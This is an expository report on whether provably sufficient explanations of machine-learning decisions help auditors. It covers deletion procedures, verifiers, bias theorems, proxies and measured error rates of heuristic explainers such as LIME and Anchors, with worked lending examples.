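# Whether provably sufficient explanations make automated decisions more auditable

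## What a provably sufficient explanation is and what auditors want from one

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. A model takes a list of facts about a person, called features, and returns a decision. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, so researchers have written programs that explain single decisions after the fact. Most of these programs rely on sampling or approximation, and their explanations are not guaranteed to be true of the model. A smaller line of research, which took shape around 2018, uses methods from logic and software verification to produce explanations that come with a proof.

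A provably sufficient explanation is a set of features, say an applicant's income and repayment record, together with a proof that no permitted change to the other features alters the decision as long as those features keep their values. An obvious user is an auditor, who could be a regulator, a court expert, a hired firm or a group of affected people, but must be outside the provider's control. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and issues its decisions and explanations. Whether the proof helps an auditor depends on whether the explanation is true of the model, whether a person can use it, and whether an outsider can confirm it. A proof settles only the first of these questions.

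### The definition

Let f be the model, x the input that it has judged, and D the set of permitted inputs. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation of the decision f(x) if the following holds:

for every x′ in D: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each feature i in S, then f(x′) = f(x).

The explanation is provably sufficient when a verifier has proved this for every x′ in D. A verifier is a program that either proves a statement about all inputs in a region or finds an input for which the statement is false.

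The set of all features trivially meets the definition, so researchers look for smaller sets. A sufficient explanation is subset-minimal if dropping any single feature breaks the guarantee. A stronger requirement is that no other sufficient explanation of the same decision has fewer features.

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) illustrates the difference with a classifier that decides university admission from four yes/no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. It admits a student who has all four, and that decision has three subset-minimal explanations: work experience and good grades; work experience, first-time application and the exam; and first-time application, the exam and good grades. The first is the smallest. A decision thus seldom has only one sufficient explanation.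 Shih and his co-authors also trained a classifier to guess the party of US congressmen from 16 votes, and one congressman's classification had 30 such explanations.

A sufficient explanation guarantees the model's decision but not its confidence. The admissions classifier gives the student with all four features a probability of 0.997 and admits anyone at 0.5 or above. If work experience and good grades are fixed, the probability never drops below 0.906. If work experience, first-time application and the exam are fixed instead, it can drop to 0.564, which is only narrowly enough for admission. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) reports that ordinary sufficient explanations often guarantee much less confidence than the model had in the original case, and proposes a variant in which the user sets a minimum confidence. Explanations with this stronger guarantee generally needed more features,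 though often only moderately more.

A wrong diagnosis or an unlawful refusal has sufficient explanations just as a sound decision does, because the definition does not require the decision to be correct.

### The deletion procedure

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no features: B (the applicant has no recent default), A (the applicant has a high income) and P (the applicant belongs to a protected group). P is a protected feature, which means the decision may not lawfully depend on it. The model approves an applicant if B and (A or P) is true, so every applicant must have no recent default, and those outside the protected group must also have a high income.

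An applicant with A = B = P = 1 gets the loan. To find a subset-minimal explanation, we start with all three features fixed and try freeing them one at a time. If approval still follows whatever values the freed features take, we leave the newly freed feature out of the explanation. Otherwise, we fix it again. The explanation we get depends on the order in which we try the features.

| Order | Feature tested | Features still fixed | Does approval always follow? | Outcome |
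|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, P | A | B, P | Yes | Drop A |
| | B | P | No: B = 0 brings a refusal | Keep B |
| | P | B | No: A = P = 0 brings a refusal | Keep P |
| P, B, A | P | A, B | Yes | Drop P |
| | B | A | No: B = 0 brings a refusal | Keep B |
| | A | B | No: A = P = 0 brings a refusal | Keep A |

The first run ends with {B, P} and the second with {A, B}. Both are sufficient and subset-minimal, and both have the smallest possible size because no single feature guarantees approval. Only one of them contains the protected feature, although the model and the applicant are the same.

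Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) applied this procedure to neural networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. The procedure calls a verifier once per feature. Finding an explanation of the smallest size is far harder and can take exponentially many calls in the worst case. They also found that the explanation depended on the order in which features were tested. On images of handwritten digits, testing the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right produced an explanation made up of the bottom part of the picture. They called this explanation logically correct but conceded that it might not satisfy some users, since it gives no reasonable hint of why the network read the digit as it did. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre produced a different, equally valid explanation.

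The procedure keeps a feature when the verifier cannot prove that freeing it is safe. A verifier that settles every question will then have found a concrete input with a different decision. In the lending example, the test of B finds an applicant with a recent default whom the model refuses. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) collects these inputs and delivers them with the explanation, one for every feature in it.

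### How a verifier answers for a neural network

With three yes/no features, anyone can check all eight possible applicants by hand. A neural network with continuous inputs allows infinitely many applicants, so the verifier has to check them together.

Ignatiev and his co-authors check whether S is sufficient by translating the network into constraints. Each unit in their networks computes a weighted sum t of its inputs and outputs t if it is positive and 0 otherwise (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). For each unit, the translation writes t = y − s, where neither y nor s may be negative, and adds a switch z that is 0 or 1. If z = 1, y must be 0; if z = 0, s must be 0. As a result, y equals the unit's output. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which handles linear constraints with some whole-number variables, then searches for a solution that satisfies the constraints for the whole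 network, keeps the features in S at their fixed values, and makes the network return a different class. If there is no solution, S is sufficient. Any solution is a counterexample.

Another method needs less computation because it works with ranges of values. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) illustrates it with a toy network that has three inputs between 0 and 1. On the input (0, 1, 1), the network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it predicts class 2. Suppose the second and third inputs stay fixed at 1 while the first varies. One hidden unit has the weights 2, 2 and 1, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the rest of the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. These ranges do not overlap, so no value of the first input can change the prediction, and the second and third inputs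 are a sufficient explanation.

These ranges can be too wide, because the calculation combines extreme values of different units that no single input produces at once. If the final ranges overlap, the verifier cannot determine whether the answer is yes or no. A verifier that can fail in this way is called incomplete. The deletion procedure can still use an incomplete verifier safely if it keeps every feature for which the verifier gives no answer. The resulting explanation is sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features.

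### Which changes the guarantee covers

The definition depends heavily on the set D of permitted inputs, which a reader of an explanation can easily overlook.

In the original version, D is the whole input space, so the free features may take any value. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) excludes combinations that cannot occur, such as an applicant aged twenty with thirty years of employment. An explanation then has to hold for fewer inputs and can be shorter. Later work on neural networks mostly allows each free feature to change by at most a radius ε, which makes verification more manageable. Wu and her co-authors also argue that allowing unlimited changes may be too coarse to be useful. That seems right for images, since few people care how a digit classifier reacts when most of the picture is replaced with noise.

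The radius weakens what an explanation guarantees to an auditor of lending decisions. If income may move by 5,000 euros, leaving it out of the explanation means only that the decision would have been the same for someone whose income differed by up to that amount. The guarantee is even less useful for a protected feature coded as 0 or 1. With a radius of 0.1, the verifier considers values such as 0.9, which no applicant has, and never compares a member of the group with a non-member. The explanation can also contain no features at all. As Wu and colleagues point out, this happens whenever no change within the radius alters the decision, and the remedy is a larger radius. Because two explanations that list the same features can guarantee very different things, an auditor who does not know D can learn little from either.

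### Explanations that come without a proof

This report compares provably sufficient explanations with the four kinds of explanation most common in practice. The first three below are heuristic explanations, meaning that a program computes them by sampling or approximation, without proof.

LIME generates inputs close to the one being explained, collects the model's decisions on them, and fits a simpler model, usually a linear one, to the results. The simpler model shows which features mattered for decisions on inputs close to the original.

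SHAP, which comes from game theory, scores each feature by how much the model's average output shifts when that feature's value is fixed, across all combinations of the other features. For the approved applicant above, if all eight profiles are equally common, B scores 0.46 and A and P score 0.08 each.

Anchors looks for a set of features that makes the same decision highly likely, as estimated from samples. Shih and his co-authors describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of their own explanations, for which the likelihood is always 1. If the eight profiles are equally common, fixing B alone leads to approval in three cases out of four, so {B} would pass as an anchor at a threshold of 70 percent even though it is not a sufficient explanation.

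A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually the closest one, that receives a different decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, give the typical wording: Mr. Smith would have received the loan had his income been 10,000 euros higher. It is easy to check with the model that such an input receives a different decision. It is harder to establish that no closer input does, and many search methods do not establish this.

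The formal alternative has older roots than any of these. Engineers had long used prime implicants, the term in logic for minimal sufficient conditions, to simplify circuits and trace faults. Shih, Choi and Darwiche applied them to classifiers by compiling a probabilistic model into a decision diagram, a graph from which a program can compute the prime implicants. Ignatiev and his co-authors used a solver instead of compiling the model, which extended the method to any model that can be written as constraints. They called the results abductive explanations, which are also known as prime implicant explanations or sufficient reasons.

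### What an auditor may want to know

An auditor may want to check the stated reason for one decision, such as the lender's claim that an applicant got the loan because of her income and clean record. A sufficient explanation suits this task well because it turns a vague "reason" into a statement that is either true or false.

Often the auditor is instead looking for a forbidden dependence, where two applicants who differ only in P receive different decisions. In the lending example, among applicants with a clean record and no high income, a member of the group gets the loan and a non-member does not. Whether such a pair exists is a question about the whole model, and one applicant's explanation may not cover the cases where the dependence occurs.

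An auditor may instead have to judge the model overall, including its error rates, its treatment of different groups and its fitness for the purpose. A single explanation helps with this but still leaves many possible decision rules, as the lending example shows. Eight possible applicants allow 256 rules, of which 128 approve our applicant. An auditor who also learns, and believes, that {A, B} is a subset-minimal sufficient explanation can narrow the list to 36.

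Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this kind of counting into a general test. They call an explanation informative only if the functions that fit both the decision and the explanation form a less complex class than the functions that fit the decision. Anchors, the method they study that is most similar to sufficient explanations, pass this test for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. A proof would remove an anchor's sampling error but would not by itself enlarge the region the anchor covers, and an auditor learns little about the rest of the model from a true statement about a tiny region.

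### Whom the auditor is dealing with, and what she can see

Much of the research on explanations assumes that the provider wants them to be good. Bordt and his co-authors call such settings cooperative. A firm debugging its own model is in a cooperative setting, and so, roughly, is a company building a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial setting, because it knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal and so has an incentive to give her one that doesn't help.

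*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob's model rejects Alice's loan application. Bob finds two counterfactuals. Alice would have succeeded with a higher income and two more years of work, or if she were a man. He prefers explanations that change few features, which favours the second, but he sends her the first. Researchers call it fairwashing when a provider explains an unfair model in a way that makes it look fair, and Bob does this without telling Alice anything false.

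A dishonest provider of sufficient explanations would have similar options. He could claim that an insufficient set is sufficient, report {A, B} but omit {B, P}, or run the verifier on a clean model and make decisions with another. A proof of sufficiency rules out the false claim, as long as someone other than the provider can check the proof. It does not prevent selective reporting, and it rules out the switched model only if something shows that the proof applies to the model in use.

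How much an auditor can do about this depends on her access. With the least access, she sees only the decisions and explanations for a set of cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study this case in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* because they consider it the most realistic, since a valuable model is intellectual property and providers disclose as little as they can. With query access, an auditor can choose inputs and see what the model does with them. With full access, she has the model's internal parameters and perhaps the training data. Hinns and his co-authors note that even a provider who hands over his complete procedure may have tried alternatives and left them out.

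Whether an auditor has full access to a model or can only query it matters a great deal for sufficient explanations, because the neural-network verifiers described above work on the model's parameters. An auditor limited to queries can refute a claimed explanation with a single counterexample, but can confirm one only by testing every combination of the free features, which is practical only when there are few combinations. This takes two queries for {A, B} in the three-feature lender example, but more than 33 million for a model with 30 yes/no features and an explanation that fixes 5 of them.

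Bordt and his co-authors argue that an examiner who may query the model does not need the provider's explanations, because she can look for problematic decisions directly. They had heuristic and counterfactual explanations in mind, but the argument seems to apply even more strongly to proofs, because an auditor who has the parameters and a verifier can check directly whether P ever changes a decision. Sufficient explanations would then need another purpose, such as telling an affected person about her own case or helping auditors who will never get that kind of access.

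### The case that proponents make

Proponents start from the harm a false explanation can do. Wu and her co-authors imagine a dermatologist's diagnostic model whose explanation mentions only the patient's skin lesions, even though the model gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions but different skin tones. The explanation is wrong and may hide a bias. A verifier that let skin tone vary would find a counterexample and reject it. Wu and her co-authors therefore consider methods without guarantees unfit for high-risk uses, and Bassan and colleagues recommend certified explanations for safety-critical ones.

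Ignatiev and colleagues observe that an exact definition also lets one test whether a heuristic's output is sufficient and, if it is, remove superfluous features. Formal explanations would be useful for this even where they are too slow for daily use.

Work on provably sufficient explanations has appealed to law and responsibility from the start. Shih and colleagues tied "why" questions about classifiers to the assignment of blame in legal systems. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), a paper on image classifiers that compare an input with stored examples, cites the European Union's AI Act and data protection regulation as signs of demand for trustworthy systems. It also holds that basing an explanation on formal logic makes it more trustworthy.

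The argument about false explanations is the strongest of these. In the lending example, {B} looks plausible and a sampling method might accept it, but a verifier refutes it at once. The claim about trust is harder to assess because it draws a conclusion about the recipient's attitude from a property of the explanation. Ignatiev and his co-authors take it as generally accepted that small explanations are easier for people to understand, and their experiments measured size and computing time but did not involve human readers. In the proponents' examples, the verifier also runs on the same model that makes the decisions, and whoever runs it has no reason to cheat. A bank's own engineers can meet these conditions, but an applicant who has only a letter from the bank cannot tell whether anyone has met them.

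## What proven sufficiency shows about discrimination

An auditor who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the model's decisions depend on a protected feature. For models with yes/no features, logic determines exactly how much she can learn about this from a true explanation. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) proved two theorems on the question in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, and later studies that use sufficient explanations to look for bias build on them.

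### The two bias theorems

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier biased if at least one of its possible decisions is biased. Bias in this sense means only that a decision depends on protected features, whether that helps or harms the person concerned. The definition ignores error rates and how often each group succeeds. The explanations in their theorems are subset-minimal, and the features left out of an explanation may take any value.

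They prove that a decision is biased if and only if every one of its subset-minimal explanations contains a protected feature. A classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has a subset-minimal explanation that contains a protected feature.

The lending model approves an applicant who has no recent default (B) and either has a high income (A) or belongs to the protected group (P). These three yes-or-no features give only eight possible kinds of applicant, so we can list every explanation.

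| Applicant | Decision | Subset-minimal explanations | Would switching P change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1, P = 1 | Approve | {A, B} and {B, P} | No |
| A = 1, B = 1, P = 0 | Approve | {A, B} | No |
| A = 0, B = 1, P = 1 | Approve | {B, P} | Yes |
| A = 0, B = 1, P = 0 | Refuse | {A, P} | Yes |
| A = 1, B = 0, P = 1 | Refuse | {B} | No |
| A = 1, B = 0, P = 0 | Refuse | {B} | No |
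| A = 0, B = 0, P = 1 | Refuse | {B} | No |
| A = 0, B = 0, P = 0 | Refuse | {B} and {A, P} | No |

Two decisions are biased, and both concern applicants with a clean record and no high income. One of these applicants belongs to the group, and the model approves her only because of P. Her only explanation is {B, P}. Two other decisions each have one explanation that contains P and one that doesn't. The remaining four have no explanation that contains P, although the same biased model made them.

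When several features are protected, the explanations of a biased decision may have no protected feature in common. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich hometown. His admission has two explanations, one combining his good grades with his sex and the other combining them with his hometown. He would still be admitted if only his sex or only his hometown were changed, but not if both were. An auditor who changes protected features one at a time would therefore miss this bias.

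### Why presence proves more than absence

The theorem on classifiers rests on a short argument. Suppose S is a subset-minimal explanation of the decision f(x), and S contains P.

1. Without P, the set S is no longer sufficient. So there is an input y that agrees with x on all the other features in S and gets a different decision.
2. This y must differ from x in P. Otherwise it would agree with x on the whole of S and get the same decision.
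3. Change P in y back to the value it has in x, and call the result z. Now z agrees with x on the whole of S, so f(z) = f(x).
4. The inputs y and z differ only in P and get different decisions.

For {B, P}, y is an applicant outside the group who has a clean record but not a high income. The model refuses this applicant but approves them if we make them a member of the group.

One explanation can thus prove that the model depends on P. The evidence is also unusually easy to check. The provider's verifier already found y when testing whether P can be freed, so an auditor who can query the model only has to run y and z through it, without trusting the proof of sufficiency or the program that produced it.

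The argument holds only if the sufficient set is minimal. The set of all three features is sufficient for every decision, so P's presence in it is not a sign of discrimination. A provider with an incomplete verifier may report P only because the verifier could not decide whether the set was sufficient without it, so the auditor should also ask for the counterexample.

An explanation without P shows much less. {A, B} proves that P makes no difference to applicants with a high income and a clean record. This shows that the decision is unbiased, since the theorem on decisions requires only one explanation without a protected feature. But the proof covers only two of the eight possible applicants, and the biased pair is among the other six. Refusals whose only explanation is {B} reveal even less, because an auditor who obtained every explanation of such a decision would still find no mention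 of P.

A decision can also have a protected feature in some of its sufficient explanations but not in others. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) states that such a decision is unbiased but the classifier must be biased. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of Lisa, who applies to Bob's college with good grades, a passed exam and a rich hometown, which is the protected feature. Her grades and exam suffice for admission, so the decision to admit her is unbiased. Her grades and hometown also suffice, which means that the college treats some other applicants unequally. For example, Nancy and Heather are both women with good grades who failed the exam, but only Heather, who comes from a rich hometown, is admitted.

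Explanations that omit P would show that the model never depends on P only if together they covered every permitted input. That is conceivable for a model with three features, but a model with 30 yes/no features has more than a billion possible inputs. A few hundred explanations of actual decisions are unlikely to cover them all unless each explanation fixes very few features.

### Who chooses the explanation

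The provider normally sets the order in which the deletion procedure tests the features. The provider can therefore keep P out of our first applicant's explanation by testing P first, and the proof is still valid.

Whenever the procedure tests P first, all the other features are still fixed, so it keeps P only if switching P alone changes the decision. A lender who always tests P first therefore reports P for the two biased decisions and no others. He leaves out exactly the explanations from which an auditor could have inferred bias against other people. Hinns and colleagues' example of the two counterfactuals involves the same kind of selection.

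An explanation can omit a protected attribute without anyone intending it. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) works through the approval of a woman called Hawa by a model trained on German credit data. Gender happens to be second in the paper's list of features, and the procedure immediately frees it to vary, so it does not appear in the resulting explanation.

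The lender cannot always leave P out, however. For the approved group member without a high income, every sufficient explanation includes P. To keep P out of her letter, the lender would have to give a false explanation, which a verifier would reject. True explanations therefore protect a person fairly well against concealment in her own case, but give an auditor of the whole model little protection.

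An auditor could require the provider to test P last, after freeing as many other features as possible, which takes no extra work. This works for our first applicant, because the procedure returns {B, P} whichever of A and B it tests first. For the last applicant in the table, the result depends on that order. Testing in the order B, A, P gives {A, P}. In the order A, B, P, the procedure frees A, keeps B because a clean record might bring approval, and then frees P because anyone with a recent default is refused, leaving {B}. Testing P last therefore makes the dependence on P more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee it. The auditor also needs some way to confirm that the provider followed the required order.

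### Asking about the feature itself

An auditor can consider all the explanations of a decision instead of relying on one. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature necessary if it occurs in every subset-minimal explanation of a decision, and relevant if it occurs in at least one. With a single protected feature P, the decision is biased if P is necessary, and the classifier is biased if P is relevant to any of its decisions.

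Necessity is easy to test. Huang and colleagues show that it takes one check of sufficiency, on all features except the one in question. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) simplifies the test further by showing that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the decision. For a yes/no feature, this takes one additional run of the model, even if the model is a large neural network. An auditor who can query the model can therefore find out whether a particular decision is biased without an explanation or a proof. With k yes/no protected features, she has to try every combination of changes, which takes 2ᵏ − 1 additional runs, or three in Bob's case.

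Relevancy is harder to check, because P may occur only in an explanation that nobody has computed. Huang and colleagues avoid listing explanations by looking for a set of features that is sufficient but stops being so when P is removed. Every subset-minimal explanation inside such a set contains P. They give an algorithm for monotone models, in which raising a feature never lowers the outcome. The lending model is monotone, so we can trace the algorithm on our first applicant.

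A solver proposes a set that contains P, such as {P}. The algorithm sets the free features to their lowest values and then to their highest. The model refuses when A = B = 0 and approves when A = B = 1, so {P} is insufficient and the next proposal must contain A or B. The solver then proposes {B, P}, which is sufficient because the model approves whether A is 0 or 1. Next, the algorithm frees P too, and the model refuses when A = P = 0, so P is relevant. If the model had still approved, the solver would have excluded this set and proposed another.

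Each step runs the model on only a few inputs, and the algorithm assumes nothing about the model's internal workings. An auditor limited to queries can therefore confirm a sufficient explanation of a monotone model with two queries, instead of trying every combination of the free features. But she must know that the model is monotone, which a handful of queries cannot establish. The number of proposals can also become very large. Huang and colleagues prove that relevancy is NP-hard for monotone models, so no known method is fast in every case.

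The cost depends heavily on the type of model and on the question:

| Question about P | Cost |
|---|---|
| Is P necessary for this decision? | One more run of the model if P is a yes/no feature |
| Is P relevant to this decision, in a decision tree? | Fast: time proportional to the number of features times the square of the tree's size |
| Is P relevant to this decision, in a monotone model? | NP-hard |
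| Is P relevant to this decision, in a neural network? | At most Σ₂ᴾ, where a solver may face a hard problem for each candidate in a hard search |
| How many explanations of this decision contain P? | #P-complete, so no fast method is known, even for trees with yes/no features |

The bound for neural networks comes from Huang and colleagues, and the results on decision trees come from Capdevielle and Cifuentes.

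Listing all the explanations would answer all these questions for a given decision, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of features, and an incomplete list is risky. Darwiche and Hirth point out that some programs compute only enough explanations to reproduce the model's behaviour. Their example is a classifier that returns yes if X and Z are true, or if Y is true and Z is not. An input with X = Y = Z = 1 has the explanations {X, Z} and {X, Y}, but such a program may leave out {X, Y} as redundant. If Y is the protected feature, the list would then fail to show the dependence on it.

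Darwiche and Hirth propose combining all the explanations of a decision into one formula, called the complete reason. For our first applicant, this is "B and (A or P)". The formula reduces to B when P is true and to "A and B" when P is false. Because the two results differ, the classifier is provably biased. If they had been the same, the classifier could still have been biased in other decisions. The method takes linear time regardless of the number of explanations, once the model has been compiled into a suitable circuit. Darwiche and Hirth mention compilers for Bayesian network classifiers and some types of neural network, so the method is not available for every model.

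An auditor with full access can skip the explanations and check directly whether any two inputs that differ only in P receive different decisions. For neural networks, *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) finds that checking whether a feature is redundant for every input is strictly easier than checking whether it is redundant for one decision. A solver can refute fairness in this sense by finding one such pair of inputs, but to show that P is relevant to one decision, it has to find a set of features and prove something about all the inputs that share their values.

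### When the radius keeps the protected feature from changing

The two theorems assume that P can take both of its values. If each free feature can change by at most ε, where ε is less than 1, P cannot switch values, so a biased decision can have an explanation that omits P.

A small numerical version of the lending model illustrates this. It approves an applicant when 2B + A + P is at least 2.5, which is the same rule as before for applicants whose features are all 0 or 1. A group member with a clean record and no high income (A = 0, B = 1, P = 1) scores 3, so the model approves her. Outside the group she would score 2, and the model would refuse her.

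Suppose the inputs must stay between 0 and 1 and the radius is 0.3. The procedure tests P first and lets it fall as far as 0.7. The score drops to 2.7, which still brings approval, so P leaves the explanation. If B also falls to 0.7, the score is 2 × 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.1, which is too low for approval, so B stays. A is already 0 and can only rise, so it leaves. The explanation is {B}, so the stated reason for her approval is that she had no recent default. A verifier can prove that B is sufficient for approval across all permitted inputs, even though she would have been denied the loan if she were outside the group.

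The verifier never checks P = 0, so whether P stays in the explanation depends on how steeply the score falls near P = 1. If P is the only free feature here, the score can fall no lower than 3 − ε, so the explanation can omit P at any radius up to 0.5.

A small radius can also make the presence of P in an explanation misleading. The verifier may keep P because of a counterexample in which P = 0.4, a value no actual person has. If the network's score rises and falls between P = 0 and P = 1, both of those values could lead to approval while 0.4 leads to refusal. The explanation would then include P even though no actual person would be treated differently because of it.

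The auditor can avoid both errors by requiring every yes/no feature to be exactly 0 or 1 and applying the radius only to quantities such as income. The argument with y and z then works again, and every sufficient explanation of a biased decision includes P. She still learns about other applicants only if their incomes lie within the radius.

### Proxies and impossible applicants

A lender can replace P with the applicant's postcode in the model's inputs. Switching P then changes no decision and no explanation contains P, so the model is formally unbiased, no matter how closely postcode follows group membership.

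One way to handle a proxy such as postcode is to declare it protected. Darwiche and Hirth do this in passing when they list zip code with gender and ethnicity as features that a decision should not use. All their results then apply to it, but someone must first decide which features count as proxies, and the theorems don't help with that.

Sonna and Grastien try to detect proxies using known facts about real applicants. In their German credit example, the model rates a man called Yahya a good risk. The explanation for this rating consists of his age, his savings, the duration of his last credit, his wish to buy a car and his being single. It does not mention gender, but the dataset contains no single woman who wanted credit for a car, so everyone who fits the explanation is a man. They call an explanation a factor of proxy discrimination if it omits the protected feature but all the real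 people it applies to share the same value of that feature.

This would catch a lender whose postcode rule applies only to members of one group. But if even one resident from outside the group shares the listed features, the explanation no longer applies to that group alone, and the test finds nothing. Most proxies correlate with group membership without being exclusive to it, so the test would miss them. The fact about single women also comes from the dataset, so it may reflect how someone collected or coded the data as much as who applies for credit.

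Sonna and Grastien judge Yahya's rating fair because they can construct a matching explanation for women that leads to the same result. This judgement depends on a mapping that pairs men's explanations with equivalent ones for women. In their framework, someone has to supply the mapping, and an auditor and a lender might well disagree about it.

The bias theorems also depend on which applicants can exist. Sonna and Grastien show that if a proxy exists, there are two models that agree on every real person, although only one is biased by the formal definition. They take an unbiased model and reverse its decision for one impossible person, such as a single woman who wants credit for a car. An auditor who ignores such constraints may therefore accuse a lender of bias based on decisions about people who do not exist.

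An auditor may wrongly clear a decision-maker of discrimination if the explanations she relies on ignore constraints between features. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) imagines an adoption agency that records whether the child is the same race as the first parent, whether the child is the same race as the second, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. Only the last feature is protected, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. The agency approves a couple if both parents match the child, or if neither does and the parents match each other. For a family of one race, the only explanation seems to be that both parents match the child, which is acceptable. But if two of the three matches hold, the third must hold as well. Among the combinations that can occur, the agency therefore approves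 exactly the couples who share a race, and the only explanation left is the protected feature.

Constraints can even rule out the pair of inputs on which the proof of bias depends. In another of their examples, a firm pays a bonus only to men, and the law allows three months of parental leave only to women. If a woman has taken this leave, no permitted applicant differs from her only in sex. Step 3 of the argument above fails because changing an applicant's sex can produce a person the constraints rule out. Switching this woman's sex therefore can't test for bias, even though the refusal of her bonus plainly depends on her sex.

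Cooper and Bousdira therefore define fairness through explanations. They take the constraints into account, discard any explanation that applies to strictly fewer possible cases than another, and call the decision fair if some remaining explanation contains no protected feature. The woman's refusal counts as unfair because sex is its only explanation. Testing the explanations of all decisions gives the same verdict on a classifier as switching the protected features if no constraint links protected and unprotected features. With such a constraint, the two tests can disagree, and this is the clearest case in which explanations add something to a direct search for pairs.

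The addition makes auditing harder. The search for pairs is coNP-complete, which puts it within reach of ordinary logic solvers. For the tests based on explanations, Cooper and Bousdira show only that the problem belongs to classes that are probably much harder. An auditor also needs a correct list of constraints. If the provider supplies that list, the provider decides which applicants count as possible and therefore what the proof covers.

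### A study of help-seeking in technology workplaces

In *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026) applied the test for biased decisions to 1,257 responses to a survey on mental health among technology workers. About 79 percent of the respondents identified as male, and 635 had sought treatment. They reduced each response to 19 yes/no features, including age above 31, family history of mental illness, knowledge of the employer's benefits and willingness to talk to co-workers. They treated gender as the protected feature and coded it as male or not male.

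A single-layer neural network trained to predict who had sought treatment was right in 74 percent of cases. This figure covers all 1,257 responses, apparently including those used for training, so it may overstate how well the network would do on new people. The network was then translated into logical constraints, and a solver checked whether each person's prediction had a sufficient explanation that did not include gender.

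For 864 people, at least one explanation left out gender. For the other 393, or 31 percent, every explanation included it. The network predicted that 290 of these 393 people would not seek treatment and that 103 would. The study's percentages imply that the network made about 610 predictions that someone would not seek treatment, so nearly half of those would have changed if the person's recorded gender had been different. Only family history was indispensable more often, in 627 predictions.

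The study also gives a realistic example of an uninformative explanation. For one respondent whom the network predicted would seek treatment, the procedure found eight features that were together sufficient for the prediction, including family history, not knowing how to find help at work and being able to talk to a supervisor. It tested gender second and dropped it from the explanation. Someone who read only this explanation would not learn that hundreds of the network's other predictions depended on gender.

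The method identifies the individuals affected by bias, which Sonna and colleagues count as a strength, but the explanations are not needed for this. Capdevielle and Cifuentes's result implies that running the network once more on each response with gender switched would give the same 393 people. The study does not include the test for relevancy, which does require reasoning about explanations, so the number of predictions with gender in at least one explanation is unknown and may be much higher than 393.

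No outside auditor took part, and the researchers had full access to a model they had built themselves. They did not look for proxies of gender among the other 18 features. They note that some of the dependence on gender may reflect real differences, such as depression after childbirth. Their count of biased predictions does not settle whether a workplace programme may use gender for that reason.

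## Errors and manipulation in heuristic explanations, and which of them a proof excludes

The theorems about bias hold only for explanations that are true of the model. LIME, SHAP and Anchors do not guarantee this, so an auditor who uses them needs to know how often their explanations are wrong and whether a provider can deliberately make them wrong. Several studies have measured the unintentional errors by checking heuristic explanations with exact logical tools, including the kind of solver that computes provable explanations.

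### How often heuristic explanations are insufficient

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested LIME and Anchors on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees and pick the class with the highest total. They trained a model on each of five public datasets, which cover income (adult), bad loans (lending), reoffending (recidivism and compas) and credit risk (german). They obtained an explanation for each distinct person in the data, then used a solver to search for any input that has the same values for the features listed in the explanation but gets a different decision.

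One toy example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes. When the model classified a pit viper as a reptile, Anchors gave the explanation that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad has none of these either, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model uses only tail, feathers, six legs, fins, backbone, milk and venom, so hair and teeth play no part in its decision. The Anchors explanation also omits the tail and the venom, the only features the model uses that distinguish the two animals. The solver's explanation has six features, including the tail.

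| Dataset | People explained | Anchors: insufficient | Anchors: sufficient but too long | LIME: insufficient | LIME: sufficient but too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 61.3% | 7.9% |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 94.1% | 4.6% |
| compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 71.9% | 20.6% |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 85.3% | 14.6% |

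Over all 15,467 people, about 64 percent of the Anchors explanations and 61 percent of the LIME explanations were insufficient. The lending data are the exception, probably because that model's decisions depend on so few features. A subset-minimal explanation there needed 1.4 of the nine features on average, so a heuristic has few features to miss.

The test is somewhat unfair to LIME, which weights features without implying that the most heavily weighted ones suffice for the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues set LIME to return as many features as a provable explanation of the same decision contained, then treated those features as if they were meant to be sufficient.

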